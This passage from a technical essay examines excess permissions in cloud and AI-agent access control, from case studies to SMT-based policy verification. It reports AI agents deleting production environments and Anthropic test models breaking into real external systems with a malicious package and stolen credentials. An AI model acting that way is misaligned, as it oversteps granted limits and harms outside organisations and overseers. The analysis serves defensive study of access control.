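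An analysis of the bank's access policies to find which roles could read every bucket would have flagged the firewall's role, since a firewall has no obvious need for customer records. The same analysis would have missed the error in the firewall's settings, because those were not access policies. In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues (2020) ask why heavy spending and compliance standards have not prevented such leaks. Part of the answer may be that a company can comply with a rule that every server must have a role and a policy without anyone working out what the policy allows.

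### A support policy that changed overnight

AWS writes and maintains some of the policies in its customers' accounts, including one for the automated systems of AWS Support. In a security notice, AWS (2021) disclosed that this policy had "inadvertently included" permission to read stored files. The permission was in place from 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until AWS reversed the change at 08:23 the next morning.

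The fault was in the provider's layer, and for customers it was a clear case of drift. Their accounts contained a broader grant for eight hours and 35 minutes, although they had not made or wanted any change.

AWS maintains that no harm was possible because only a small set of support systems can take on the role, and those systems have no function for reading customers' files, whatever the policy allows. By contrast, Spectral's security scanner rule *Ensure 'AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy' policy does not use 'v20' policy version* rates the risk as critical and states that the new version gave the AWS support team access to all data in customers' buckets.

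The two descriptions differ because Spectral considered only the text of the policy, while AWS also considered the software that uses it. Effective permissions cover only requests that could arise, so a request for a file cannot be in E if no system that can take on the role is able to make it. If AWS is right, the policy had a dangerous line but produced no unintended permission. Customers have to trust AWS about how its support systems work, but they can check whether anyone used the grant that night if they kept either of two kinds of log that, according to AWS, record every access to stored files.

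Policy analysis would have immediately found the added permission to read files, because AWS publishes every change to its managed policies and comparing the new version with the old one reveals the addition. Spectral's rule is a weaker check. It looks for the faulty version by number, so it would miss the same mistake in a later version. A rule that forbids any file-reading action in the support policy would catch the mistake in any version, and AWS announced that it was adding safeguards for this purpose.

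Such a rule has to run continually because AWS can change the support policy after a customer has approved it. AWS's change log for its Chinese regions records another edit on 26 October 2026, covering the debugging of services ranging from email to machine learning, so the policy now differs from the text a customer would have approved in 2021.

### The Kiro outage

Kiro is an Amazon coding agent that the company's own engineers use. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down in one region. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro was responsible. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources claimed that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate an environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour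 AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It described the harm as very small, with one service affected in one of 39 regions and no customer inquiries. Amazon had already told the newspaper that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

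The two accounts are compatible. Amazon says a role allowed too much, and the newspaper's sources say an agent used what the role allowed. If both are right, E already included the deletion before Kiro started work, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand.

Even if Amazon's argument is right, the agent still matters, because the chance that someone will use an unintended permission depends on who holds it. An engineer asked to fix a small fault would probably hesitate before deleting a production environment, whereas the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database within seconds. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". This is one anonymous person's account, but Amazon's remedies do include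 mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a second person to review a request before it takes effect.

The same employee mentioned two outages, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Gizmodo reported that the earlier event did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may therefore have had an internal incident that it does not count as affecting AWS, but no published source confirms or rules this out.

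The evidence that this was an inheritance error is thin. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a retelling of the newspaper's story, adds that Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it. Those permissions were wider than intended, so the change did not trigger the usual approval by several people. Amazon mentions a misconfigured role in its statement but does not say how Kiro came to use it.

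If the retelling is accurate, the deletion resulted from two errors together. The engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro received all of it, including any permissions its task did not need, so E(Kiro) equalled E(engineer). Let T be the set of requests the task needs. If the deletion was not in T, limiting Kiro to E(engineer) ∩ T would have blocked it, even with the engineer's role still misconfigured.

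An analyst could have found the fault by checking the policies against the rule that nobody may delete a production environment without a second person's approval. The check would have shown that this engineer's role broke the rule. This works only if the approval requirement is part of the access policy. If it is only a team's custom, the policies of a correctly configured role and a faulty one may look the same.

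### Default roles for new agents

A role may also be too broad when an agent is created. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that runs agents. The toolkit sets up an agent's software, memory and role with one command. Unit 42 found that the role it created covered the whole AWS account instead of only the agent's own resources. The role let each agent read and change every other agent's memories, download every stored container image (a packaged program with its files) and start any other agent.

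Unintended access grows with the square of the number of agents. If each of n agents needs to read only its own memory, only n pairs of agent and memory are intended. The default roles allow all n² pairs, so n(n − 1) are unintended. A company with 10 such agents has 90 unintended pairs, and one with 200 has 39,800.

An agent needs another memory's identifier to read it. Unit 42 found that identifier inside the other agent's container image, which the same role could download. Someone reviewing each permission separately could miss that being able to download images and read memories together exposes private conversations.

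The right to start other agents has an even larger effect. Under the default roles, every agent could start all the others, so each could indirectly do anything that any of them could do. The roles also let an agent run code in any of the account's code interpreters, each of which acts with its own role. A reviewer who listed only the permissions of a harmless-looking agent would miss most of what an attacker could do with it.

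This is an inheritance error if a company expects the toolkit to give each agent suitable permissions, because one template passes account-wide grants to all of them. But AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and should never be used in production. On that view, the roles suit a test account, and the fault is drift, which occurs when a company moves an agent into production but keeps the grants meant for testing.

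AWS responded by changing its guidance. For a time, its documentation warned that the policies its AgentCore command-line tool created were "not suitable for production environments". By December 2026, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* reserved broad deployment permissions for development and testing. It also explained that no single least-privilege deployment policy could fit every project because projects use different resources.

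The same documentation includes a sample role for a running agent. This role is far narrower than the one Unit 42 examined, and doesn't let the agent access other agents' memories or interpreters or start other agents. But it does let the agent download every container image in the account within one region. It also allows an action that issues an access token for any user the caller names, without verifying that user's identity. Elsewhere in the documentation, AWS advises production users to deny this action if their application has verified tokens. A team that copies the sample and fills in only its own region, account number and agent name will keep both permissions.

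#### One identity for many agents

Google's Vertex AI service had a similar default in a different layer. In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers built a malicious agent, deployed it in their own project and extracted the credentials it ran under. The credentials belonged to a Google-managed identity that agents used unless the customer supplied another. The researchers could use them to list and read every storage bucket in the project, the same two abilities the firewall's role had at Capital One.

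Google creates this identity for each project and product, not for each agent, so all the agents that rely on the default share one set of permissions. To narrow one agent's permissions, an administrator must give it its own identity, which Google recommends. Google also revised its documentation to describe how the service uses such identities, and has since changed the deployment process that the researchers used.

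The credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software repositories, including container images that form the core of the service. Google confirmed that the identity could not alter the production images, so an attacker could not have used it to send tampered software to other customers.

An access token's scopes limit which services it can be used for. The agent's tokens had broad scopes that included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The agent could not use those services by default because nobody had granted its identity the matching permissions. Unit 42 still considered the scopes a weakness because customers could not edit them. If an administrator later grants the agent access to Gmail by mistake, the scopes will not block it.

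Neither investigation reports a real victim. Both were demonstrations by a company that sells products for finding excess permissions, and both assume that an attacker already controls an agent. But anyone can check the central findings by reading the permissions in the roles, and AWS and Google responded with new guidance.

Policy analysis would have easily flagged the AgentCore roles because they used an asterisk in place of a resource's name, which a text search can find. It could also have found the Vertex AI default, since Google's documentation lists the identity's permissions, but an analyst who examined only customer-created identities would have missed it. Only Google could have found the access to its private repositories through policy analysis, because it controls the policies that govern them.

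### Tests that could reach the internet

A permission fault can also be in the environment an agent runs in, outside every policy written for the agent. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

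The fault was in the test environment's network settings. In its July report on the first three incidents, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its partner had known of the misconfiguration, and that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it. Neither company has said publicly whether the environment was misconfigured from the start or changed later. An analysis of the models' tool permissions would not have found the fault, but one that included the network's rules could have.

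Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, comparing E and I would not have flagged the connection, even though the model misused it.

Anthropic first treated its incidents as mostly operational failures, then concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Amazon presented bad access control and bad AI behaviour as competing explanations for the Kiro outage, but Anthropic accepts that both can contribute to one incident.

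### How common excess permissions are

Incidents usually become public because they do harm, so they cannot show how common the underlying faults are. Suppose a population of N agents, a share p of which have at least one unintended permission. Let h be the chance that such a permission leads to harm, and d the chance that the harm becomes public. The expected number of public incidents is

N × p × h × d

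With 100,000 agents, ten public incidents would fit p = 1% and h × d = 1% just as well as p = 50% and h × d = 0.02%. The incident count alone therefore can't show whether 1% of agents are misconfigured or half of them are.

Publicity also favours the most damaging cases. The Capital One intruder took data from more than 30 organisations, but prosecutors named only Capital One when they announced her conviction. They did not report how many accounts her tool had scanned, so even her systematic search cannot show what share of accounts were misconfigured. The researchers' findings are also a selected sample, because security companies look where they expect to find problems and publish when they find them.

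Anthropic's search for further incidents is unusual because the number of transcripts searched is known. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million, reviewed 9.2 million of them with Claude, and found nothing else as severe. The search counted serious incidents rather than permission faults, so it would not include a test with an open internet connection that the model did not use. Most of the transcripts probably came from environments without such a connection. The gap in the initial scan suggests that organisations with less thorough records may not know about all their incidents.

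#### What surveys measure

Surveys give percentages for AI security problems in general, not for configuration drift or inheritance errors. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three in four said their organisation had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had accessed data it should not have seen or started an unapproved action. The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells security software.

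In a random sample of 1,100 respondents, a figure of 25% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Respondents' limited knowledge is a larger problem. In the same survey, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest may have had incidents they never noticed. Respondents also cannot report unintended permissions that no agent has used.

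Counting organisations instead of agents also hides the rate of issues per agent. Suppose each agent in a company has the same independent chance r of causing a reportable issue during the year. A company with n agents then has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of at least one issue. For that chance to reach 75%, r would have to be about 13% in a company with 10 agents, but only 0.1% in a company with 1,400. "Three in four organisations" could therefore reflect badly configured agents or simply large fleets.

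Figures become even harder to interpret when vendors repeat them without the details behind them. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the claim that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, but gives neither the sample nor the method. Kolhe works on agent products at Okta, which sells identity software. Risky behaviour here includes both unauthorised access to systems and improper exposure of data, which can have different causes.

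In Kolhe's main example, a chief financial officer connects an agent to a shared chat channel, and a junior analyst asks it about the pay budget. The agent retrieves files that the officer may read, then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel. The officer's permissions may be right, but the system failed to check who would see the answer. Kolhe proposes that the agent retrieve only what every member of the channel may read, which is the intersection rule applied to people. A survey that counts this case together with the Capital One role does not measure how many roles are too broad.

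Vendors also have a reason to ask questions that produce large numbers, but even a disinterested survey would have these limits. To measure excess permissions directly, researchers would have to draw a random sample of agents, compute E for each from its policies, and ask the people responsible to state I. The survey Zorz reports suggests the last step would be difficult. Only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other control.

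### What policy analysis would have caught

In most of these incidents, the excess permission was obvious once somebody looked at the right policy. The Capital One role, the AWS support policy and the AgentCore roles each contained a grant that an analyst could have questioned as too broad, even without a statement of what it was meant to allow. The incidents were harder to prevent than this suggests, because a large company may have hundreds of broad grants, many of them necessary, and the analyst would not have known which one an intruder was about to use. These incidents may also under-represent faults that arise only when several layers combine, because investigators find a single bad line more easily than a bad combination.

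Faults can also go uncorrected after they are found. According to the consent order, Capital One's internal auditors missed many weaknesses, and the board failed to press management on some of the concerns they did raise. The OCC's penalty announcement (2020) also cites the bank's failure to correct its deficiencies promptly. The last column of the table therefore covers only whether an analysis could have flagged a possible fault.

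| Incident | Layer at fault | Inheritance error or drift | Harm | Would policy analysis have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Role of a single firewall | Origin unknown; the grant widened with each new bucket | Data of over 100 million people stolen; $270 million in fine and settlement | Yes for the role, no for the firewall's settings |
| AWS support policy, 2021 | Policy maintained by the provider | Drift | None, according to AWS | Yes, by comparing two versions |
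| Kiro outage, 2025 | Engineer's role, reportedly passed to the agent | Inheritance error, if press accounts are right | One service down in one region | Yes, if the approval requirement was part of the policy |
| AgentCore default roles | Template for each agent's role | Inheritance error; drift if kept in production | None reported; demonstration only | Yes, by searching for account-wide grants |
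| Vertex AI default identity | Identity managed by the provider and shared by agents | Inheritance error | None reported; demonstration only | Yes for the customer's storage; only Google could check its own repositories |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Network settings of the test environment | Unknown | Models broke into real outside systems | Only if the analysis included network rules |

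## How a solver proves what a policy allows

Reading policies is an unreliable way to find faults that arise only when several rules combine. An analyst can instead translate the policies into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula true. A single query can cover every possible request, including those no agent has made.

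### Why test requests miss faults

An administrator could test invoice-bot completely with five requests, one for each action. This stops working when rules also depend on file names, amounts or network addresses. Suppose a faulty rule lets an agent make payments from a block of 256 internet addresses, out of about 4.3 billion. A million tests with random addresses would have only about a 6% chance of hitting that block.

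Testers can choose better cases than random ones, but they tend to choose cases they already have in mind. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. An AI agent rewrites it as "production and port 80, or port 443". Every test in production still passes, but the new rule also allows port 443 outside production, because "and" binds more tightly than "or".

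Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) point out in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* that each test also needs an oracle, someone or something that can supply the right answer.

Searching a policy's text for dangerous patterns needs no test requests, but it can misjudge what a rule does. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) compares two policies for a message queue. Both are written to let anyone send a message if it comes from a named source. The second adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which makes the condition true even when a request has no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. A search that flags every policy open to "anyone" would wrongly reject the first policy, and a search that accepts any policy with a condition would miss the flaw in the second.

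### From policy to formula

An AWS policy consists of statements that allow or deny. AWS permits a request if at least one allow statement matches and no deny statement does. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", Backes and colleagues write this as

(S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ …)

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the allow statements and T₁, T₂ and so on are the deny statements. Each statement is itself a formula. It is true when the principal, the action and the resource each match an entry in the statement's lists and all its conditions hold.

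This is the union rule again, so invoice-bot's three files translate directly. Let a be the requested action. The three allow lists together contain all five actions, and the deny lists contain send and exec:

Allowed(a) = (a = read ∨ a = search ∨ a = send ∨ a = pay ∨ a = exec) ∧ ¬(a = send ∨ a = exec)

The company's intention also becomes a formula:

Intended(a) = (a = read ∨ a = search ∨ a = pay)

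An unintended permission is an action that makes the first formula true and the second false. The analyst therefore gives the solver this query:

Allowed(a) ∧ ¬Intended(a)

The first part of Allowed leaves five candidates. The deny lists remove send and exec, and ¬Intended removes read, search and pay. No candidate is left, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that E − I is empty.

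If the engineer removes the global deny on exec, as in the emergency repair before the payment deadline, the last part of Allowed shrinks to ¬(a = send), and a = exec makes the whole query true. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives exec as a counterexample, a request that the system would allow but the company does not want. An administrator can try that request on the live system without understanding the logic behind it.

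Swapping the two formulas gives Intended(a) ∧ ¬Allowed(a), which finds requests that the system wrongly blocks.

The formula has to contain the combining rule that the product really uses. If Aᵢ(a) and Dᵢ(a) mean that layer i allows or denies the action, nearest mention becomes

Allowed(a) = A₃(a) ∨ (¬D₃(a) ∧ (A₂(a) ∨ (¬D₂(a) ∧ A₁(a))))

With the original three files, the query is satisfiable at exec in this version because the developer's layer allows exec. If an analyst encoded union for a product that uses nearest mention, the proof would be valid but would describe a different system from the product.

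The analyst also has to decide which values the variable a may take. Suppose the finance department writes pay* instead of pay. If a may be any string, the solver can return payroll or a meaningless string such as pay7 as a counterexample, because pay* also matches longer strings that start with "pay". If a may only be an action that exists today, the solver finds no counterexample until an update adds payroll. Allowing any string causes some false alarms but exposes the fault before it can do damage. Allowing only existing actions requires a new check whenever a tool gains an action.

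### Comparing two versions by their effect

A company can compare a new policy with the old one even if it has never written down what access it intends to allow. The idea goes back at least to Margrave, a tool Fisler and colleagues built for policies in XACML, a standard policy language. They had in mind an administrator who hides a leaked document by quickly editing a policy, without knowing what else the edit changed.

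The main example in the Margrave paper is a university's rules for grades. Faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants and mistakenly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight combinations that gain access, which vary by whether the teaching assistant is also a student, whether the action is assigning or viewing, and whether the grade is internal or external. Four of the eight involve external grades, which adding assistants should not have affected. A reviewer can notice this without stating any rule in advance. After the university corrects the policy, the list contains only internal grades.

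Margrave can also check a policy against stated rules. One rule for the university was that nobody may both assign and receive external grades. A later version of the policy let relatives of faculty take courses, and Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could break the rule. Each role was reasonable on its own, and a tester would have had to think of that combination to catch the error.

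Margrave uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. A decision diagram branches on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is a student, until it reaches a decision. It stores identical branches only once, which usually keeps it small. A policy for conference-management software had 50 such questions, which allow about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of answers, but its diagram had 1,268 nodes.

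With an SMT solver, the comparison takes two queries. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives them as

Old ∧ ¬New and ¬Old ∧ New

A solver can compare the versions of a policy before and after an edit with two queries. The first looks for access that the edit removes, and the second looks for access that it adds. If both are unsatisfiable, the versions are equivalent, even if their text differs. For the emergency repair of invoice-bot, the first query is unsatisfiable and the second returns exec. If the analyst also leaves the principal open, the second query covers every agent that gains exec from the change, not only invoice-bot.

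A solver normally returns one counterexample per query, which proves that the two versions differ but does not show everything that changed. A reviewer who sees only a harmless example might approve an edit that also contains a harmful change. A comparison tool should therefore exclude each difference it has already found and query again, or summarise all the differences.

### Zelkova and the difficulty of strings

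Zelkova, which Amazon described in 2018, applies this method to AWS policies. Its basic operation checks whether one policy is no more permissive than another. Users can state a requirement as a second policy, so they don't need a separate logical language.

Backes and colleagues illustrate this with exam files. The first policy lets students read the exam, and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first does. The first does not allow everything the second does, because the second also lets people outside the course read the whole folder, including the answers.

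To prevent this, the university can write a policy that acts as an upper limit. It allows reading files only from the university's own network and allows every unrelated action. If Zelkova proves that a course's policy is no more permissive than this limit, nobody can read the files from outside the network.

Names and wildcards are the hard part. In AWS policies, an asterisk matches any number of characters and a question mark matches exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into checks on how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. For the pattern ab\*bc, checking only the beginning and end would wrongly accept "abc", which begins with "ab" and ends with "bc". The pattern requires two b's, so Zelkova excludes "abc" explicitly.

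For a\*b\*c\*d, the same kind of check would accept "acbd", which has the b and c in the wrong order. In an allow statement, this mistake would overstate access and raise a false alarm. In a deny statement, it would overstate what AWS blocks and could hide a real permission. Zelkova translates such patterns into regular expressions, a more precise notation for sets of strings.

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Most real policies are much easier to analyze than the worst case, and Zelkova usually answers in a fraction of a second.

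Zelkova reduces the remaining risk by running three solvers in parallel and taking the first answer. Z3 and CVC4 are general-purpose solvers. Amazon built the third, Z3Automata, as an extension of Z3 for regular expressions because small changes to a formula could keep the other two running indefinitely. For example, Z3 and CVC4 both failed to determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. No string does, because the first pattern is the second with the added requirement that a b directly follow the a.

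In a sample of one million satisfiable queries, Z3 was fastest 959,543 times, CVC4 39,932 times and Z3Automata 525 times. When Z3Automata was fastest, the other two would often never have finished. In a million unsatisfiable queries, Z3Automata was never the fastest.

Zelkova returns "unknown" if no solver finishes in time or if a policy contains something it cannot translate. An organisation should treat such a policy as unchecked. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete. This means Zelkova never misses a real violation but can report a false one, so its proofs are more trustworthy than its alarms.

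### Why separate results cannot simply be combined

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS often uses several to decide a request. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) use three cases to show why analysing each policy separately and joining the results with "and" or "or" fails.

A role called Ace in AWS account 111 tries to read a file in Photo, a storage bucket in account 222. Ace and the bucket may each have a policy. If the bucket has one, it grants access to account 111 as a whole and does not mention Ace.

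- In case A, only the bucket has a policy. AWS denies the request, because nobody in account 111 has passed the access on to Ace.
- In case B, only Ace has a policy. AWS denies the request, because the bucket's owner has not granted anything.
- In case C, both policies exist. AWS allows the request, because the owner trusts account 111 and account 111 has passed the access on to Ace.

| Case | Ace's policy allows Ace | Bucket's policy allows Ace by name | Bucket's policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
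|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | deny |
| B | yes | no | no | deny |
| C | yes | no | yes | allow |

The first two results in each row come from analysing each policy separately for Ace's request. Cases B and C have the same two results but different decisions, so no rule for combining those results can be right in both cases. Joining them with "and" would report case C as denied when it is allowed.

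The missing information is in the fourth column. Amazon's IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer gets it by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once as though Ace were asking and once as though account 111 were. Without any explicit deny, the decision for a role in another account is

own(Ace) ∧ (bucket(Ace) ∨ bucket(111))

An explicit deny in any of these evaluations blocks the request. The analyser expresses such rules in its own small language, uses Zelkova for each policy, and then translates the whole into one formula. It can also handle longer chains of delegation, such as from an organisation to an account to a role.

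This kind of delegation suits a company that keeps its agents in one account and its data in another, because the data team doesn't need to know about every agent. It also lets an administrator in the agents' account give a new agent access to the data without changing the bucket's policy. A reviewer who analyses only that policy will not find any agents named in it.

#### Testing the model against the engine

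A proof about the model is useful only if the model matches the software that makes the decisions. Barnett and colleagues compared the formal model, the real authorization engine, and a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. They generated about 1,500 test cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and whether each policy allows, explicitly denies or does not mention the request.

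The model and the engine agreed on every case. The program based on the documentation gave the wrong result in two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected the text. One case involved a permissions boundary and "NotPrincipal", an element that applies a statement to everyone except those it lists. The documentation now advises against using NotPrincipal in a deny statement for users or roles that have a boundary. Before the correction, a careful administrator could have followed the documentation and predicted the wrong decision.

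Full agreement is strong evidence but not a proof, because the comparison used only sample requests. The cases varied how policies combine but not the many ways a single policy can be written. For those, the researchers relied on years of experience with Zelkova. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the engine's code is private.

Amazon uses the analyser before changing its own service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for whole AWS accounts. It checks that a new policy does not permit access that should never exist (E − I) or block access that applications need (I − E).

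### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Zelkova had to work with a policy language that AWS customers already used. Cutler and colleagues designed the Cedar language together with its analysis, and left out features that would have made some questions impossible to decide. Cedar has no general loops and only basic string matching. Each application supplies a schema, which lists its actions, its types of users and resources, and the information attached to each. For policies that fit the schema, the translation to formulas is sound and complete, and a solver can in principle always decide the resulting formulas.

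Nested groups are one difficulty, because a solver might return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar does not permit. A rule against such cycles for all possible teams would exclude this false counterexample, but could leave the solver running without an answer. Cedar's translation instead adds the rule only for the users, teams and resources that the policies can refer to, which is enough to exclude cycles that affect the decision.

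Cedar combines rules by union, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", so invoice-bot's three files could become one set of Cedar policies. A company whose product uses nearest mention would first have to rewrite its exceptions as conditions.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation. A forbid rule that fails therefore blocks nothing. For example, if a rule forbids payments above a limit but fails on requests that lack an amount, another rule may let those requests through. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake by comparing the rule with the schema. The analysis also represents errors that the validator cannot rule out, such as a sum too large for the computer's number format.

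Changing a schema can also change what a policy means. Cutler and colleagues compare a single rule that lists several actions with a set of separate rules that each name one. The two versions are equivalent under the original schema. When somebody adds a new action to the "write repository" group, the single rule also permits the new action, but the separate rules do not. An equivalence proof from before the update no longer holds, even though neither policy has changed.

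#### Checking the analysis itself

A mistake in the translation could make the solver prove something false about a policy. In 2024 the proof that Cedar's translation was correct existed only on paper. SymCert contains proofs that a computer has checked in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Torlak reports that the proofs caught subtle bugs during development.

SymCert verifies four parts of the analysis:

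- The symbolic compiler translates each policy into a formula.
- The symbolic authorizer represents how permits and forbids combine.
- The hierarchy enforcer adds the rules that exclude circular groups.
- The counterexample extractor turns the solver's answer back into a request and data that could exist in Cedar.

A solver's answer can describe infinitely many teams and users, but a real system has finitely many, so the extractor converts the answer into a finite example. Earlier work had no verified way to do this, so there was no guarantee that every counterexample it reported was real.

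Torlak used these parts to build and verify five analyses from an Amazon service. They determine whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies ever allow the same request. The third can search for unintended permissions if someone writes the intended access as a Cedar policy. A demonstration tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of eight example applications, where one rule made another redundant or hid its effect.

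The proof assumes that the SMT solver is correct, so an error in the solver could still produce a false result. The proof also does not cover Amazon's production service, which is a separate program written in Rust. Developers compare it with the verified version every day on random inputs, which makes a discrepancy unlikely to last but does not rule one out.

### Rego and its neighbours

Many organisations write policy as code in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source authorization system. Rego is more expressive than Cedar and has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny". Policy writers define these themselves, so an analyser has to find out what each name means before it can identify a permission. Rego is also based on Datalog, a logical query language for which equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether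 they always give the same results. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build.

Rego restricts recursion so that evaluating a policy always produces a result, according to Snyk, a security company. Rego's supporters sometimes describe it as decidable, which is true in this sense. But the guarantee covers one policy and one request, and comparing two policies over all requests is a harder problem. A verifier could still handle a restricted part of Rego, or return "unknown" in difficult cases as Zelkova does.

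The common tools for checking Rego use linting and tests rather than a solver. Open Policy Agent (OPA) offers Regal, a linter that searches code for likely mistakes and poor style. Octopus Deploy's *exploring rego*, a guide to the language, covers tests, coverage reports and Regal. A coverage report shows which lines the tests have run, but a line can give the right result for one request and the wrong result for another. Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, a second implementation of Rego, is "mostly compliant" with OPA and lacks some built-in functions, so any proof about a Rego policy would have to specify which engine runs it.

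In August 2026 Google released a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which developers use to write rules in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The verifier uses the Z3 solver to compare two rules or to check that a requirement always holds. In one example, a policy should refuse any workload that has neither an administrator nor an approval. The verifier finds that an earlier line in the policy admits privileged workloads to production without checking for either.

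The verifier reports "Inconclusive" instead of a violation when a possible fault depends on a custom function it cannot translate. It also examines nested data only to a limited depth. The announcement describes the verifier's results as certain for all inputs but does not explain what it reports when data is nested beyond that limit. Users with deeply nested data need to know this before they can treat "Verified" as a complete proof.

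### What a proof leaves out

Margrave's developers later advised against analysing policies in isolation because, as the slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* put it, policies "exist as companions to systems". A proof covers the formula the analyst gave the solver, but the running system may differ from it in several ways.

#### A wrong model

The mistake may be in the schema, which defines the vocabulary a policy uses. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a musician who wants band members to be able to download her new album. If the schema gives each user a role and the policy allows anyone whose role is "band member", members of any band can download it. The correct schema links the album to a band and the band to its members. If both the policy and the requirement use the first schema, the solver will prove that they agree. No later check can detect the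 error, so somebody has to catch it when reviewing the schema.

Assumptions can also hide faults. Margrave's first counterexample for the university's policy was a single request to both receive and assign a grade, which XACML permits. The researchers then restricted Margrave to requests with one action, and the counterexample disappeared. That restriction is reasonable if the university's software never sends combined requests, but if it does, the analysis misses a real fault.

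#### Missing policies

*How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how a smaller company tried to prove that its employees cannot reach customers' data. Stedi, which provides software for storing and processing data, wrote its own translation of AWS policies for Z3. In one check, the company expected only three roles to have access. The analysis also flagged a role that could read any stored file but not write one.

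An employee might also take on one role, use it to take on another in a different account, and so reach a role with access to a customer's data. Stedi avoided searching for all such chains by copying its organisation-wide policies into each customer's account and analysing the roles there. Its translation left out policies attached to resources, so the analysis could miss access that those policies grant directly. It also left out conditions, which can make access look broader or narrower than it is, because an allow without its condition appears to grant too much and a deny without its condition appears to block too much.

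For agents in Microsoft Entra, the analysis also has to include the permissions they inherit from their blueprints.

#### Code that skips the check

Cedar decides only the requests that the application sends to it. If a developer forgets to call Cedar for one function, that function has no access control, whatever anyone has proved about the policies. The application also supplies the data for each decision. If its list of finance staff is out of date, Cedar will apply even a correct rule to the wrong people.

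With OpenClaw's bundled tools, a solver could have proved that an operator's policies excluded a tool even though the agent still received it. A proof about the policies therefore also needs evidence that the system checks every request against them.

The gap is widest when a rule exists only in the model's instructions. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) proposes using an SMT solver to check that agents in work such as customer service follow policy, because instructions alone cannot guarantee compliance.

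#### What an allowed tool can really do

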